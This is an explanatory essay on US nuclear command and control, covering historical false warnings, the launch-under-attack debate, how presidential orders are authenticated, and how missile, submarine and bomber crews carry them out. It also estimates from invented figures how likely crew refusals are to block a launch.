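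The most recent public objection came on 24 November, when the Democratic senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. They argued that leaders may see lower-yield weapons as more "usable", and that this raises the risk of a catastrophic war (Wilkins, 2026, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons*).

An anecdote in Blair's article supports part of Colby's case. A retired general told Blair that Carter, in an exercise, responded angrily to a limited Soviet strike by ordering a massive one, which all but guaranteed an all-out Soviet reply. A good small option might have helped Carter. But the senators worry that when nobody has yet used a nuclear weapon, a small option makes it easier to be the first. More options could reduce the danger in the first case and increase it in the second, and they would not give the president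 more time in either.

### When the warning was wrong

People, components and the weather have all caused false alarms. On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large incoming Soviet attack. Data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning computers. Officers called a conference and checked directly with the satellite and radar sites, which had detected nothing. By then, fighters had taken off, as had the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president on board. Press reports at the time said the alarm lasted six minutes.

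On 3 June 1980, displays at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles approaching, and then 220. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD's own displays showed no attack, and the sensors had reported none. The fault came back three days later, which helped engineers trace it to a 46-cent computer chip in the equipment that sent NORAD's data to the other command posts. The equipment constantly sent test messages in which the number of missiles was zero, and the chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

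Robert Gates, later defense secretary, wrote in his memoirs that an aide woke Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 220 incoming missiles, then raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about to phone the president when the aide called again to say that other sensors showed nothing. Gates attributed the alarm to an exercise tape, which matches the 1979 false alarm, but the hour better fits the one in June 1980.

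Blair writes that warning crews took eight minutes, instead of the three allowed, to cancel the two scariest alarms, and that their superiors dismissed the crews on the spot. He does not name the alarms, but they are most likely the two described above. He presents this as a sign of how little time the schedule leaves for doubt. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated for the Senate in 1980, counted 147 occasions in 18 months when officers had to evaluate whether a possible threat was real, in addition to some 3,700 routine evaluations.

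The best-known Soviet case came shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the satellite-warning centre south of Moscow when the system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Within about five minutes he told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew that the satellite system was new, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He later said that he had been only about half sure. Investigators found that sunlight reflected from high clouds had triggered the false alarm.

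Petrov had no authority to launch anything. He had to decide what to tell his superiors, and nobody can know what they would have done with a different report. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad.

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. It looked like a missile from an American submarine, and the warning reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket carried instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia in advance, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Tracking showed that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and it came down near Spitsbergen about 24 minutes after launch. Some specialists doubt that Yeltsin was ever close to a decision.

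On 13 January 2018, a state emergency worker in Hawaii sent phones and broadcasters a message that a ballistic missile was inbound and that this was not a drill. The military warning system had detected nothing. Knight-Boyle follows early reports that the worker pressed the wrong button, but a federal inquiry later found that he had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. The state agency took 18 minutes to issue a correction by email and 38 minutes to send one by text message. Knight-Boyle asks what people would have assumed in those 38 minutes if the United States had been at war with a nuclear-armed opponent.

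A calculation with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose the sensors never miss an attack, and on one day in 10,000 they wrongly report one with high confidence. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, about 99 in every 100 such reports are false. If a crisis raises the chance of attack to one in a hundred, about 99 in every 100 reports are true. Officers are right to take the state of the world into account, as Petrov partly did. But false alarms are no rarer in a crisis, and one then would look very convincing.

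Sagan called the difficulty of learning from these cases "the catch 22 of close calls". They may show that the checks work, or that luck has held so far. Sagan leaned towards the second reading, drawing on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and which leave no time to spare. Ford explains that Sagan thought the American command system had come closer to fitting that description as warning became faster and more computerised. The checks did stop the alarms of 1979 and 1980, but both alarms happened in peacetime, when there was little reason to expect an attack.

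### Whether to launch under attack

A president who launches under attack uses the silo missiles before the enemy can destroy them, but cannot recall them if the warning proves false. American officials say this is an option but not a policy. Ford thinks the distinction is real, since both the United States and Russia have spent heavily on submarines and other forces that could survive a first strike. Richard Perle, a Reagan official known as a hawk, said in 1982 that there were too few minutes for a good decision and that the United States had never had a policy of launching under attack.

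Blair replied that the official policy matters less than the pressure in a real crisis. As a missile officer he had practised launch under attack until he knew it by heart. He traced the pressure to the worry Davis recalled, that the command system might not work after an attack. General Lee Butler, a former head of the strategic forces, said the military had built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before the first warhead arrived.

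Perry and Collina make the same charge in their book, taking the central phrase from Butler. Butler is a strong witness because he ran the forces, but the critics rely heavily on him. Blair adds that people who play the president in exercises still complain that the procedure "jams" them into deciding too early.

Defenders answer that the possibility of a prompt launch deters an attack. STRATCOM has said that a rapid response complicates an opponent's planning for a first strike, because the opponent cannot count on catching the missiles in their silos. In a 2019 study that Blair criticises, the Pentagon's in-house research centre even saw value in the risk that a rushed president might escalate too far, since Russia would have to allow for it. Decades earlier, the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn had doubted that the threat of a prompt launch would deter, because an enemy might find a way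 to deceive the warning system, or might not believe that any president would launch on a signal that could be wrong.

One remedy is to take missiles off alert, so that nobody can launch them for hours or days. Both sides did this with some weapons in 1991, but Ford notes that they intended to scrap most of those weapons. The usual objection is that it could make a crisis worse. If one side began to put its missiles back on alert, the other would feel obliged to follow, and whichever finished first would have a reason to strike before the other was ready.

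Ford would rather make waiting tolerable, with better missile defences and a command system that could survive an attack. Blair, who disagreed with him on much else, also wanted such a command system. Building it would take years, and the president would keep the option of a quick launch in the meantime.

Winnefeld proposes an option he calls "decide under attack". The president could order a response that begins a few hours later, using submarine missiles, bombers that had already taken off and any silo missiles that survived. The president would cancel the order if the warning proved false, but the forces would carry it out if the attack was real and killed the president.

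| | President launches at once | President does not launch | President orders a delayed response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack is real | Immediate retaliation | Possibly no retaliation | Retaliation hours later, even if the president has died |
| Warning is false | Nuclear war by mistake | A close call | President cancels the order |

The drawback is that a large real attack would destroy most of the 400 warheads in the silos. Those 400 are a little over a quarter of the warheads the United States deployed under the last treaty count. Winnefeld would keep the missiles anyway because they allow an immediate response when the president is certain and insure against a technical failure in the submarine missiles or the bombers. Bombers can already turn back, but he considers them too small a part of the force, and too rarely on alert, to do the job alone.

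Under Winnefeld's plan, a delayed launch order would be carried out unless it was cancelled. A false warning could therefore lead to nuclear war if the president ordered a delayed response and then could not cancel it, because the command system had failed or the president had died with no successor available. Winnefeld calls the odds of these events coinciding minuscule. That is reasonable if they are independent, but a cyber attack that produced the false warning might also cut the links needed to cancel the order. Even so, the delay would give officers a few hours to find the error and restore a link, a chance they would not have if the missiles were launched immediately.

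## Proving that the order is genuine

Once the president has chosen an option, officers at the NMCC must confirm that the person on the line is the president. The crews must then confirm that the order came from a command post entitled to send it. Most weapons also need an unlocking code before anyone can fire them. Blair (2018), in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*, describes separate codes held by different people. People often call all of this "the nuclear codes", which wrongly suggests that the president carries a password that fires missiles.

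| Code | Who holds it beforehand | Who or what checks it | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The president's card, or "biscuit" | The president | Officers at the NMCC | The speaker has the president's card |
| Sealed authenticator | Command posts and, in a locked safe, the crew | The crew | The order came from an entitled command post |
| Unlock code | Command posts | A lock on the weapon or in the launch equipment | The person entering it has received the code |

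### The president's card

In January 1962 President John Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff what he would have to say to the Pentagon's war room to get an immediate nuclear strike, and how the officers there could be sure the order came from him. Burr (2025), in *Presidents and the ‘Nuclear Football’*, traces the request through declassified papers. By November the Pentagon had sent the White House a folder of emergency procedures, which may have contained the answers.

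By Jimmy Carter's presidency, if not earlier, presidents carried a laminated card printed with letters and numbers. Officers at the NMCC listen to the conference and begin drafting a launch order as they hear what the president is likely to choose. When the president states a choice, the officers issue a challenge, and the president replies with a code from the card. Blair estimates that this exchange takes a few seconds.

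The president's reply serves only to identify the president to the officers waiting for it. It cannot unlock a warhead, and launch crews never receive it. According to Blair, only the NMCC and alternate command centres such as STRATCOM's hold the codes that go into a launch order, so a president who telephoned a missile base and read out the card would give the crew nothing it could check. A thief with the card would have to reach the NMCC by the right channel and then pass for the president, possibly with cabinet members who know the president's voice listening.

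### The satchel

The president keeps the card, and a military aide carries the satchel, or "football". Burr credits the idea for the satchel to Edward Beach, a naval aide to Dwight Eisenhower, and a photograph shows another aide holding an early version on the White House lawn in July 1957. Its first contents included papers authorising emergency use of nuclear weapons and draft orders for governing after an attack. Those orders would declare a national emergency, set up a censorship office and suspend habeas corpus, the right to challenge a detention in court.

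The black book of strike options was added to the satchel in 1963, with cartoons and colour schemes to make the war plan easier to follow. The satchel weighed about 30 pounds that year and about 45 by the 1990s. Carter also gave a satchel to his vice president, Walter Mondale, and later administrations continued the practice.

Published accounts conflict about what the satchel now contains. A photograph caption in Burr's article says it holds launch codes, but his own text mentions only the card that proves the president's identity. Blair's account is the better guide because he explained where each code is kept. The accounts also differ on communications gear. A caption in Blair's article says a retired satchel, now in the Smithsonian, held plans and options but no such gear. Burr cites reports, based on a journalist's social media posts, of communications gear and a tablet linked to the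 warning systems. Both could be right if the contents have changed since the Smithsonian's satchel was retired.

### The message that reaches the crew

Officers at the NMCC put the launch order into an Emergency Action Message (EAM), a coded message that Blair describes as shorter than a tweet, and send it over several channels at once. The message contains the war plan, the time to begin the strike, an unlock code and an authentication code. The crew takes a sealed code card, called an authenticator, out of its safe and compares it with the authentication code in the message. The crew members turn their keys only if the two codes match.

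The crew has the sealed card long before any order arrives. An intact seal shows that nobody has read the code inside, so nobody at the base could have used it to compose a convincing order.

A match shows that whoever wrote the message had a code that very few posts hold, but it is not direct evidence that the president took part, since none of the codes in the message come from the president. Blair writes that crews assume the president gave the order. They rely on the officers at the command post to have checked.

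This arrangement serves the "always" half of the dilemma. If crews needed a code that only the president held, an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing the president. Because the command posts hold the codes, a successor can give the order, and an alternate post can send it if the Pentagon is destroyed. But people at those posts also have what they would need to write an order that crews would believe. The two-person rule and staff vetting guard against that. Blair also worried that intruders in the computer networks might generate false presidential commands, along with the codes to support them.

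A matching code does not by itself show that the rest of the message is intact, because someone who intercepted a genuine order might try to change the war plan while keeping the code. Encrypting the whole message can prevent this, because an altered message would no longer decode properly. The government keeps its methods for protecting orders secret.

Crews may also consider the circumstances in which a message arrives. Blair writes that if a launch order reached a submarine without any earlier rise in alert, the boat would surface to confirm the order. Surfacing would give up some of the concealment that protects the submarine.

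### Locks on the weapons

Unlock codes protect against someone who has a weapon but no order. By 1960 allied air forces in Europe had aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured the bases with members of Congress and later recalled seeing a lone American sentry with a rifle guarding such aircraft. In June 1962 Kennedy ordered permissive action links, the coded locks described earlier, for the weapons in Europe.

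The lock prevents the weapon from being armed until someone enters the code. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist who has collected the public record on these devices, writes that later types disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. The launch equipment for Minuteman missiles has an equivalent lock, and the crew must enter a code from the order before a launch command will work.

Whether that Minuteman lock was once a formality is disputed. Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, wrote in 2004 that the Strategic Air Command had set the locks to eight zeros. His article, published by the Center for Defense Information, a research group he then led, said his launch checklist told crews to make sure nobody had dialled in any other digit. By his account, the command was more worried about the locks delaying an ordered strike than about an unauthorised one, and it did not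 activate them properly until 1977. Robert McNamara, who had promoted the locks as defense secretary in the 1960s, told Blair he was shocked and outraged.

*Foreign Policy* reported in January 2014 that the Air Force had denied Blair's account, telling Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. Both the denial and Blair's claim that the lock stopped nobody could be true if the lock was inactive and the zeros were only its resting position. The old checklist would probably settle the matter, but neither side has published it. Blair's version seems more likely because it is specific and first-hand, and the Air Force's denial does not explain the instruction he remembered. Even so, the zeros would have removed only one barrier, because a launch still needed more than one crew to turn its keys.

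Britain chose to do without coded locks. The BBC reported in 2007 that until 1998 the Royal Air Force armed its nuclear bombs with a key like a bicycle lock's. British submarine crews can still fire without an unlock code from London. When officials proposed coded locks decades earlier, the Royal Navy objected that it would be invidious to suggest that senior officers might defy their orders. Unlike the United States, the Navy relied on discipline rather than a device, so a missing unlock code cannot prevent its crews from firing.

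### Guessing and garbling

Longer codes are harder to guess, as two invented examples show. If the correct reply to a challenge is two letters, there are 26 × 26 = 676 possible replies, so an impostor who guesses once has a 1 in 676 chance of being right. If the reply is seven characters, each a letter or a digit, there are 36⁷, or about 78 billion, possible replies.

A two-letter reply might be adequate on a telephone, where an impostor gets one attempt and the officers can hear the voice. It would be useless on a lock that could be attacked with a machine. At a million tries a second, a machine would get through even the 78 billion combinations in about 22 hours, so a lock also has to limit the number of attempts. A longer code and a limit on attempts don't help if somebody steals the code.

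Strict checking can also block a genuine order. Suppose static or a typing error spoils each character 1% of the time, independently of the others. A two-letter code then arrives intact 98% of the time and a seven-character code only 93% of the time. If the message is sent three times and the errors in each copy are independent, the chance that all three copies of the seven-character code are spoiled is about 0.03%. But jamming, or the radio disturbance after a nuclear explosion, could spoil all three at once.

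Another remedy is to accept a code with one wrong character. The table shows the effect on the same invented codes.

| Rule | Chance that one guess succeeds | Chance that a genuine code fails |
|---|---|---|
| Two letters, exact match | 1 in 676 | 2% |
| Two letters, one error allowed | 1 in 13 | 0.01% |
| Seven characters, exact match | 1 in 78 billion | 6.8% |
| Seven characters, one error allowed | 1 in 319 million | 0.2% |

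Allowing an error makes a short code much easier to guess but weakens a long one only slightly. A long code that tolerates some errors is therefore both harder to forge and more likely to survive a garbled transmission than a short code that must match exactly. The armed services do not publish their rules for damaged messages, but any rule has to set how much error to allow for a code of a given length. Officers must settle this before a crisis, because letting a crew decide how much of a mismatch to overlook would defeat the purpose of having a code.

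### Lost cards and separated aides

In one of the best-known failures, Bill Clinton lost his authentication card for months, Knight-Boyle reports. General Hugh Shelton, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the end of Clinton's presidency, gave the fullest account in his 2010 memoir. A Pentagon official came every month to inspect the card, and an aide would say that the president had it but was in an important meeting. The inspectors accepted this without seeing the card, so the loss came to light only when the card was due to be replaced. Shelton thought Clinton had assumed that the aide had it.

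Carter is said to have left the card in a suit that he sent to the dry cleaner's. Burr tells the story as fact, while Knight-Boyle presents it as rumour.

On 30 March 1981 a gunman shot Ronald Reagan outside the Washington Hilton. The car rushed Reagan to hospital without the aide who carried the satchel, and hospital staff removed his clothes with the card in them. Burr says someone later found the card in a shoe, while Knight-Boyle says the FBI recovered it from a hospital bin. For some hours the president had neither the card nor the satchel. Reagan was in surgery for part of that time and could not have given an order, but public accounts do not explain how the NMCC would identify a president who could give an order but had no card.

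The satchel had been separated from the president before. In Dallas on 22 November 1963, the Army warrant officer carrying it, Ira Gearhart, was at the back of Kennedy's motorcade. He hurried to the hospital and, on learning that Kennedy was dead, went to the room where Lyndon Johnson was. Burr writes that the Pentagon was meanwhile worried about where Gearhart was. Only the more senior military aides knew the combination at the time, so Gearhart could not have opened the satchel for Johnson. Johnson had sent back the satchel offered to him as vice president, and an aide briefed him on its contents during the flight to Washington.

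On 6 January 2021, as a mob broke into the Capitol, a Coast Guard officer carrying the vice president's nuclear satchel followed Mike Pence down a staircase. CNN later reported that STRATCOM had not known the satchel might be in danger. In July 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general announced a review of whether officials would learn promptly if someone lost, stole or tampered with a satchel. A thief could not have launched anything with it, but might have learned about war plans and emergency procedures.

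The latest doubt about a president's access to the satchel arose in Turkey. On 8 July 2026, at the end of a NATO summit in Ankara, Donald Trump boarded the older of the presidential 747s in front of the cameras. CBS News' *Trump secretly switched to different plane in Turkey amid Iran missile threat* (2026) reports that American intelligence had detected a credible plot to fire a missile at his plane. Trump left the 747 in a catering truck and flew to Britain in a smaller Air Force jet, a C-32A. The 747 also flew to Britain, a trip of about four hours, with staff and journalists on board.

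No major outlet's account establishes whether the aide with the satchel went with Trump. CBS does not mention the satchel, and neither does *Close Trump aides — but no cabinet officials — made secret catering truck move* (2026), a Washington Post report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Post report names three aides in the truck, mentions a few lower-profile ones, and says that unspecified military personnel stayed on the 747. The aide could have been in the truck, boarded the C-32A openly as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did, or been on the 747. One of the first two is more likely because aides have accompanied presidents on trips for decades, but that is an inference from routine, and the routine had changed that day.

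The Air Force told Axios that the 747 donated by Qatar, which Trump had flown to the summit, has nuclear command-and-control communications (*Trump's secret plane switch puts Air Force One defenses in focus*, 2026). The White House describes the older 747 as a mobile command centre. Schifrin (2026), in *How Trump secretly switched planes amid threat from Iran* for PBS, says the C-32A usually carries the defense secretary or other senior officials, who also need secure links. Without the satchel, Trump would have lacked the printed options and the aide who can set up a conference, but if he had the card and a secure line, he could still have identified himself to the NMCC and heard the options from STRATCOM. Blair had warned years earlier that secure communications are far less reliable when a president is travelling or being evacuated.

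### What a valid code cannot show

On 20 February 1971 an operator at the warning centre in Colorado, who was supposed to send American broadcasters a routine test, used the wrong tape and sent a real emergency alert. The alert was issued in the president's name and ordered normal programmes to stop. It carried the correct code word for the day, which matched the one stations kept in sealed envelopes. Several attempts to cancel the alert lacked the right code word, and a valid cancellation went out only after 40 minutes. Many stations had ignored the alert, some because it arrived at the usual time for a test.

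That system served broadcasters and had no connection to weapons, but it used the same kind of check as a missile crew. The code word correctly showed where the message came from, but not that the sender had picked up the wrong tape.

A launch order has the same weakness, because whether a code matches depends only on whether the sender has the secret. A president deceived by a faulty computer chip reads the same characters from the card as a president facing a real attack, and so does one who is drunk, deluded or giving an unlawful order. The code is equally likely to match in all these cases, so a match is no evidence of which one is true. In the earlier example, 99 of every 100 attack reports on an ordinary day were false, and authenticating an order based on one of those reports would not make the report any more likely to be true.

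Authentication can also pass on a mistaken order and make it look well tested, even when every check works correctly. If Carter had ordered a strike during one of the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, his card would have satisfied the NMCC, the NMCC's message would have matched the crews' sealed authenticators, and the unlock codes would have worked.

Defenders of the system can fairly reply that judging an order is the job of the warning officers, lawyers and advisers involved before it goes out, and that the codes were never meant to do this. A crew underground has no radar data and little idea of what the president knows. If each crew had to be convinced that the order was wise, an enemy could hope that enough of them would hesitate. But in a missile attack, the officers, lawyers and advisers may have almost no time to judge the order, and a lawyer's peacetime approval of an option depends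 on assumptions about when a president would use it.

In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a Minuteman launch officer, asked his instructors how he could know that a launch order had come from a sane president. The journalist Ron Rosenbaum recounts that the Air Force pulled Hering out of the course and later moved to discharge him. The Air Force held that a launch officer did not need to know the answer, but Hering maintained that he did.

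## How launch crews check and carry out the order

Missile crews, submarines and bombers all receive a launch order as the same short message. The president might have time to approve only one message, so it has to direct the whole response, according to retired submarine captain Mel Lyman in *Crimson Tide*, a Naval Submarine League article that corrects the plot of the 1995 film. After the message arrives, the three forces differ in how many people must agree and in whether anyone can still call the weapons back. The times below are from Knight-Boyle for the missiles and Blair for the bombers.

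| | Minuteman silos | Submarine | Bomber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act together | Two officers in each of two crews | Five people, by one former officer's account | At least two of the aircrew |
| Time from order to first launch | About 2 minutes | About 15 minutes | Roughly 8 to 12 hours |
| Recall | Impossible after launch | Impossible after launch | Possible until the crew releases the weapons |

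### The two-person rule

The two-person rule governs almost all work with nuclear weapons. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023), at least two authorised people must be present, and each must know the safety and security requirements and be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step in the task.

The same principle applies to information, so no individual or courier team may handle a set of codes that together reveal everything needed to launch. Commanders may depart from some safety rules in an emergency, but nobody may fire a weapon without a valid, authenticated order, even in wartime.

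### In a Minuteman launch centre

Two officers, a commander and a deputy, work a 24-hour shift in an underground capsule. Blair's capsule was six storeys down and hung from large shock absorbers. One officer at a time may sleep, but both must stay awake at certain times, such as when a visitor is present or the container holding their code cards is open.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how officers would have carried out a launch order at Delta One, a launch centre that is now a historic site. An alarm would sound and a coded message would come over the speaker. The officers would verify it, unlock a small red safe, take out two launch keys and strap themselves into their chairs. The commander would then read out the countdown codes one letter at a time, and the deputy would repeat each letter.

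The current sequence is similar. Both officers must authenticate the order, using the sealed card described earlier, before they send any command to the missiles. They then enter the number of the strike plan, which gives the missiles their targets. In peacetime the missiles point at the open ocean. Blair writes that one wrong digit could mean destroying Moscow instead of remote missiles in Siberia. Next they unlock the missiles with the code from the order. An officer quoted in Wiese's *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force article from the missile base in Wyoming, compares this step to cocking a pistol.

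At the time set in the order, the officers turn a key and three switches simultaneously. At Delta One the launch switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both keys. Turning the keys sends a launch vote to the missiles, which will not fire until a second vote arrives from another crew or from an aircraft. Explosive gas generators then push open the 80-ton silo doors. Blair says a crew could launch within one to two minutes of receiving the order. Nobody can disarm or recall the missiles after launch.

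Other crews watch for unauthorised launches. Normally at least two launch centres in a squadron must be able to monitor each missile and cancel a launch command. A crew that sees signs of an unauthorised command must start cancelling it immediately.

Blair had one real alarm, in 1973, when an emergency message told his crew to get ready to fire. He and his crewmate took out the keys and codes, braced for Soviet warheads and waited for an order that never came. Senior officials, worried that Moscow would send troops to the Arab-Israeli war, had raised the alert while President Richard Nixon slept. The two officers had done everything correctly without knowing who had made the decision or why.

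### On a submarine

Two junior officers decode the message, according to *Salt life* (Levin, 2018), a patrol account by a former officer of the submarine USS Nebraska. They, the executive officer (the second in command) and the captain must all agree that it is authentic. The captain then authorises the launch and the weapons officer pulls a trigger. Sagalyn, who saw the device during a drill on another submarine, describes it in *This is the trigger that could launch a nuclear war* (2015) as a black joystick with a red firing key.

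Knight-Boyle gives a slightly different list: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. Levin may have included the people who check the message, and Knight-Boyle only those who take part in the launch.

Lyman describes the checks as they stood before October 1997. The message had to be exact in format, decode properly, match the sealed card and make sense in the circumstances. The captain then announced the release of nuclear weapons over the loudspeakers, and the executive officer made a similar announcement on a separate telephone circuit. The weapons crew could not prepare for launch unless they heard both.

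The check on context gives a captain some room for judgement, but on patrol the captain has little information to go on. Levin recalls that submarines receive few radio messages, and that some of these carry sports scores, which are often wrong.

For years the Navy resisted putting coded locks on its submarine missiles, arguing that a launch already needed so many people that a lock would add nothing. In 1992 a commission led by Jeane Kirkpatrick, a former ambassador to the United Nations, recommended instead that the Navy lock up one critical component. Since 1 October 1997 the captain's key has been in a safe that the crew cannot open until they derive the combination from the launch order. A team on shore works in two groups to set the combination, and each group knows only half of it.

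Lyman says the commission rejected the idea that a rogue crew was a serious danger. One purpose of the safe was to give the captain a second, independent assurance that the order was real. The Navy accepted the new system as a safeguard against unauthorised launch on condition that it not delay an authorised launch or make the weapons less reliable.

The crew can open the safe while the submarine gets ready, so most of the fifteen minutes is spent on other steps. Blair explains that the submarine has to rise to launch depth and start the gyroscopes that guide the missiles. It can then fire one missile every 15 seconds, which would empty 20 tubes in about five minutes. Levin says only some of the submarines at sea are on alert at any time, and that the others can be ready within 24 hours.

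### On a bomber

A bomber can take off without being committed to an attack. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for U.S. Strategic Bomber Aircraft* (2024) allows crews to fly with weapons ready for a strike if the appropriate authority directs it, if they are ordered up to survive an imminent attack, or if they are authorised to deploy or disperse that way. Crews must keep the weapons in a safe configuration until they are authorised to prepare them, and can release them only on an authenticated order. If a recall message arrives, crews who control the weapons' locks from the cockpit must relock them as soon as practical.

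The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Delivery Systems* lists the ability to recall bombers among their advantages. Blair expects the first bombers to release their weapons 8 to 12 hours into a war, so a president would have hours to recall them if the radio links still worked.

The Strategic Air Command already used a version of this arrangement in 1958. The National Security Archive describes a trial called Head Start, in which the command kept nuclear-armed B-52s from a base in Maine continuously in the air for three months. Crews received frequent test messages that needed no reply, and they stayed in their orbits unless a message marked as not a test sent them towards the Soviet Union. The command called this "Positive Control", although specialists would now class it as negative control, because silence meant no attack. An enemy could therefore have kept the bombers from attacking by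 cutting the radio links.

### How many refusals it takes

A Minuteman squadron has 50 missiles and five launch crews of two officers each, and votes from two crews are enough to launch. A crew can't vote if either officer refuses, so four officers can block the launch if each belongs to a different crew. Knight-Boyle concludes that the launch would go ahead even if six officers refused, but this is true only if the six make up three whole crews, leaving two crews to vote.

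How the refusers are spread across the crews therefore matters as much as how many there are. Only 10 of the 210 ways to pick six refusers from ten officers leave two crews intact, so six refusals scattered at random would block the launch about 95% of the time.

| Officers who refuse, out of ten | Chance that the launch is blocked, if refusers are scattered at random |
|---|---|
| 3 or fewer | 0% |
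| 4 | 38% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 6 | 95% |
| 7 or more | 100% |

If each officer complies with a fixed probability *p*, independently of the others, a crew votes with probability *p*², because both officers must comply. The launch fails if fewer than two of the five crews vote, which has probability (1 − *p*²)⁵ + 5*p*²(1 − *p*²)⁴. With *p* at 90%, a crew votes 81% of the time. The chance of no votes is about 0.02% and the chance of exactly one is about 0.53%, so the launch fails roughly 0.6% of the time.

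| Chance that each officer complies | Chance that one crew does not vote | Chance that the squadron does not launch |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 2% | Less than one in a million |
| 90% | 19% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 51% | 20% |
| 50% | 75% | 63% |

If one officer in ten refused to launch, it would be an extraordinary breakdown of discipline, but it would barely change the chance that a squadron launches. Even if every officer decided by coin toss, a squadron would launch more than a third of the time. The Air Force has 450 silos, enough for nine squadrons of 50, and in that case the chance that all nine would fail to launch is under 2%.

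A submarine is much more sensitive to refusal because no other vessel can supply a missing vote. If all five people in Levin's account had to comply and none could be replaced, the chance that the submarine did not fire would be 41% if each person were 90% likely to comply, and about 5% if each were 99% likely. Someone on board might take over from a person who refused, which would lower these figures, but Levin and Lyman do not discuss that case.

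### What the arithmetic leaves out

Nobody knows the true probabilities. According to the Department of Defense, no missile officer has ever received an order to fire a nuclear-armed Minuteman III at an adversary.

Officers would not decide independently either, because all ten would receive the same message after the same training, and whatever made one of them doubt it would probably trouble the others. If everyone complied on nine occasions in ten and everyone refused on the tenth, perhaps because the order arrived on a quiet afternoon, each officer would still comply 90% of the time, but the launch would fail 10% of the time instead of 0.6%. Agreement within a crew has the opposite effect. If the two partners always made the same choice but the five crews chose independently, 90% compliance would give a failure rate of only about 0.05%, because no crew would lose its vote through disagreement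 between partners.

Both effects are plausible, and they work against each other. Blair's account of his training suggests that in a crisis most crews would comply together.

The tables also count a single vote as a failed launch. In practice, the missile equipment holds a lone launch command for a set delay, which the U.S. Air Force requires so that other crews have time to notice and cancel the command. Officers who wanted to stop a launch might therefore have to cancel another crew's vote as well as refuse to turn their own keys. However, Wiese reports that several crews can override one that tries to block an authorised launch.

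The ten officers could not prevent a launch by themselves, because a specially equipped aircraft can also launch the missiles. An officer told Wiese that this would work even if every missile officer on duty had somehow been compromised.

### Choosing, drilling and testing the crews

The military screens everyone who has access to nuclear weapons through a personnel reliability programme. According to Wellerstein, each person must, among other things, be fully qualified, pass a medical evaluation and have an official verify their reliability before taking up the post, and the evaluation continues afterwards. As far as he can tell, nothing similar applies to the president.

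"Reliable" has two meanings here. Staff at the Wyoming base told Wiese that the programme screens out both people who might try to launch without an order and people who would be less likely to turn their keys when ordered. The second meaning fits the Air Force's removal of Harold Hering from training. Blair's instructors told trainees that their willingness to turn keys was crucial to deterrence, and had them sign documents declaring that willingness without reservation. This screening should push compliance well above the figures in the lower rows of the table, though nobody has published a measurement.

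Wyoming crews train every month on war orders, the weapon system and codes, partly in a simulator where instructors may also stage fires and security emergencies. Blair estimates that a typical launch officer carries out hundreds of mock launches over several years. In his day, the exercises simulated a two-day war with pauses for negotiations, which always failed.

Repeated drills make crews fast and accurate, but they cannot show how crews would respond to a real order. Submarine drills deliberately differ from a real launch. Lyman says exercises and test launches use different words, and that the release of nuclear weapons is never announced in a drill. The crew would hear those words for the first time in a real launch. Commander John Cage of the USS Pennsylvania told Sagalyn that nobody on board wanted a launch, but "if tasked, we are going to execute that mission".

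Keeping exercises separate from real orders is a safeguard, and it has failed at least once. Blair writes that he knows of an exercise in which STRATCOM mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one. He does not say when this happened or how the crews who received it responded. Their response would be better evidence of whether crews obey launch orders than any calculation.

A 2020 STRATCOM instruction requires the services to estimate the probability that crews will receive a valid launch order and do everything needed to commit a weapon within the time limit. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines the instruction, which Hayes's institute obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. Where feasible, missile test flights begin with an exercise order, so that the test covers the crew as well as the missile. The test weapons are meant to be a random sample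 of the deployed force.

The results are secret. Hayes's main criticism is that STRATCOM's estimate of whether a warhead will reach its target leaves out the probability that crews and links will handle the order correctly, which STRATCOM reports separately. If that probability were 90%, and a warhead had a 90% chance of arriving after a perfect order, the real chance of arrival would be 81%. Hayes fears that the higher figure gives commanders and presidents too much confidence in a nuclear strike. His fear is reasonable, though he cannot show how large the gap is without the classified numbers. Test flights also cannot measure whether a crew would be willing to launch a real strike, because the crew knows that the missile carries no live warhead.

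Public reports show worse discipline among launch crews than the Air Force's own descriptions suggest. *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts an Associated Press report that in 2013 crews at two bases deliberately left the blast door of a launch centre open while one officer slept. Both officers are supposed to be awake whenever the door is open. The Air Force gave the crews administrative punishments. The same year, commanders at the Minot base in North Dakota took 17 officers off launch duty after inspectors gave the unit a poor mark for its launch skills.

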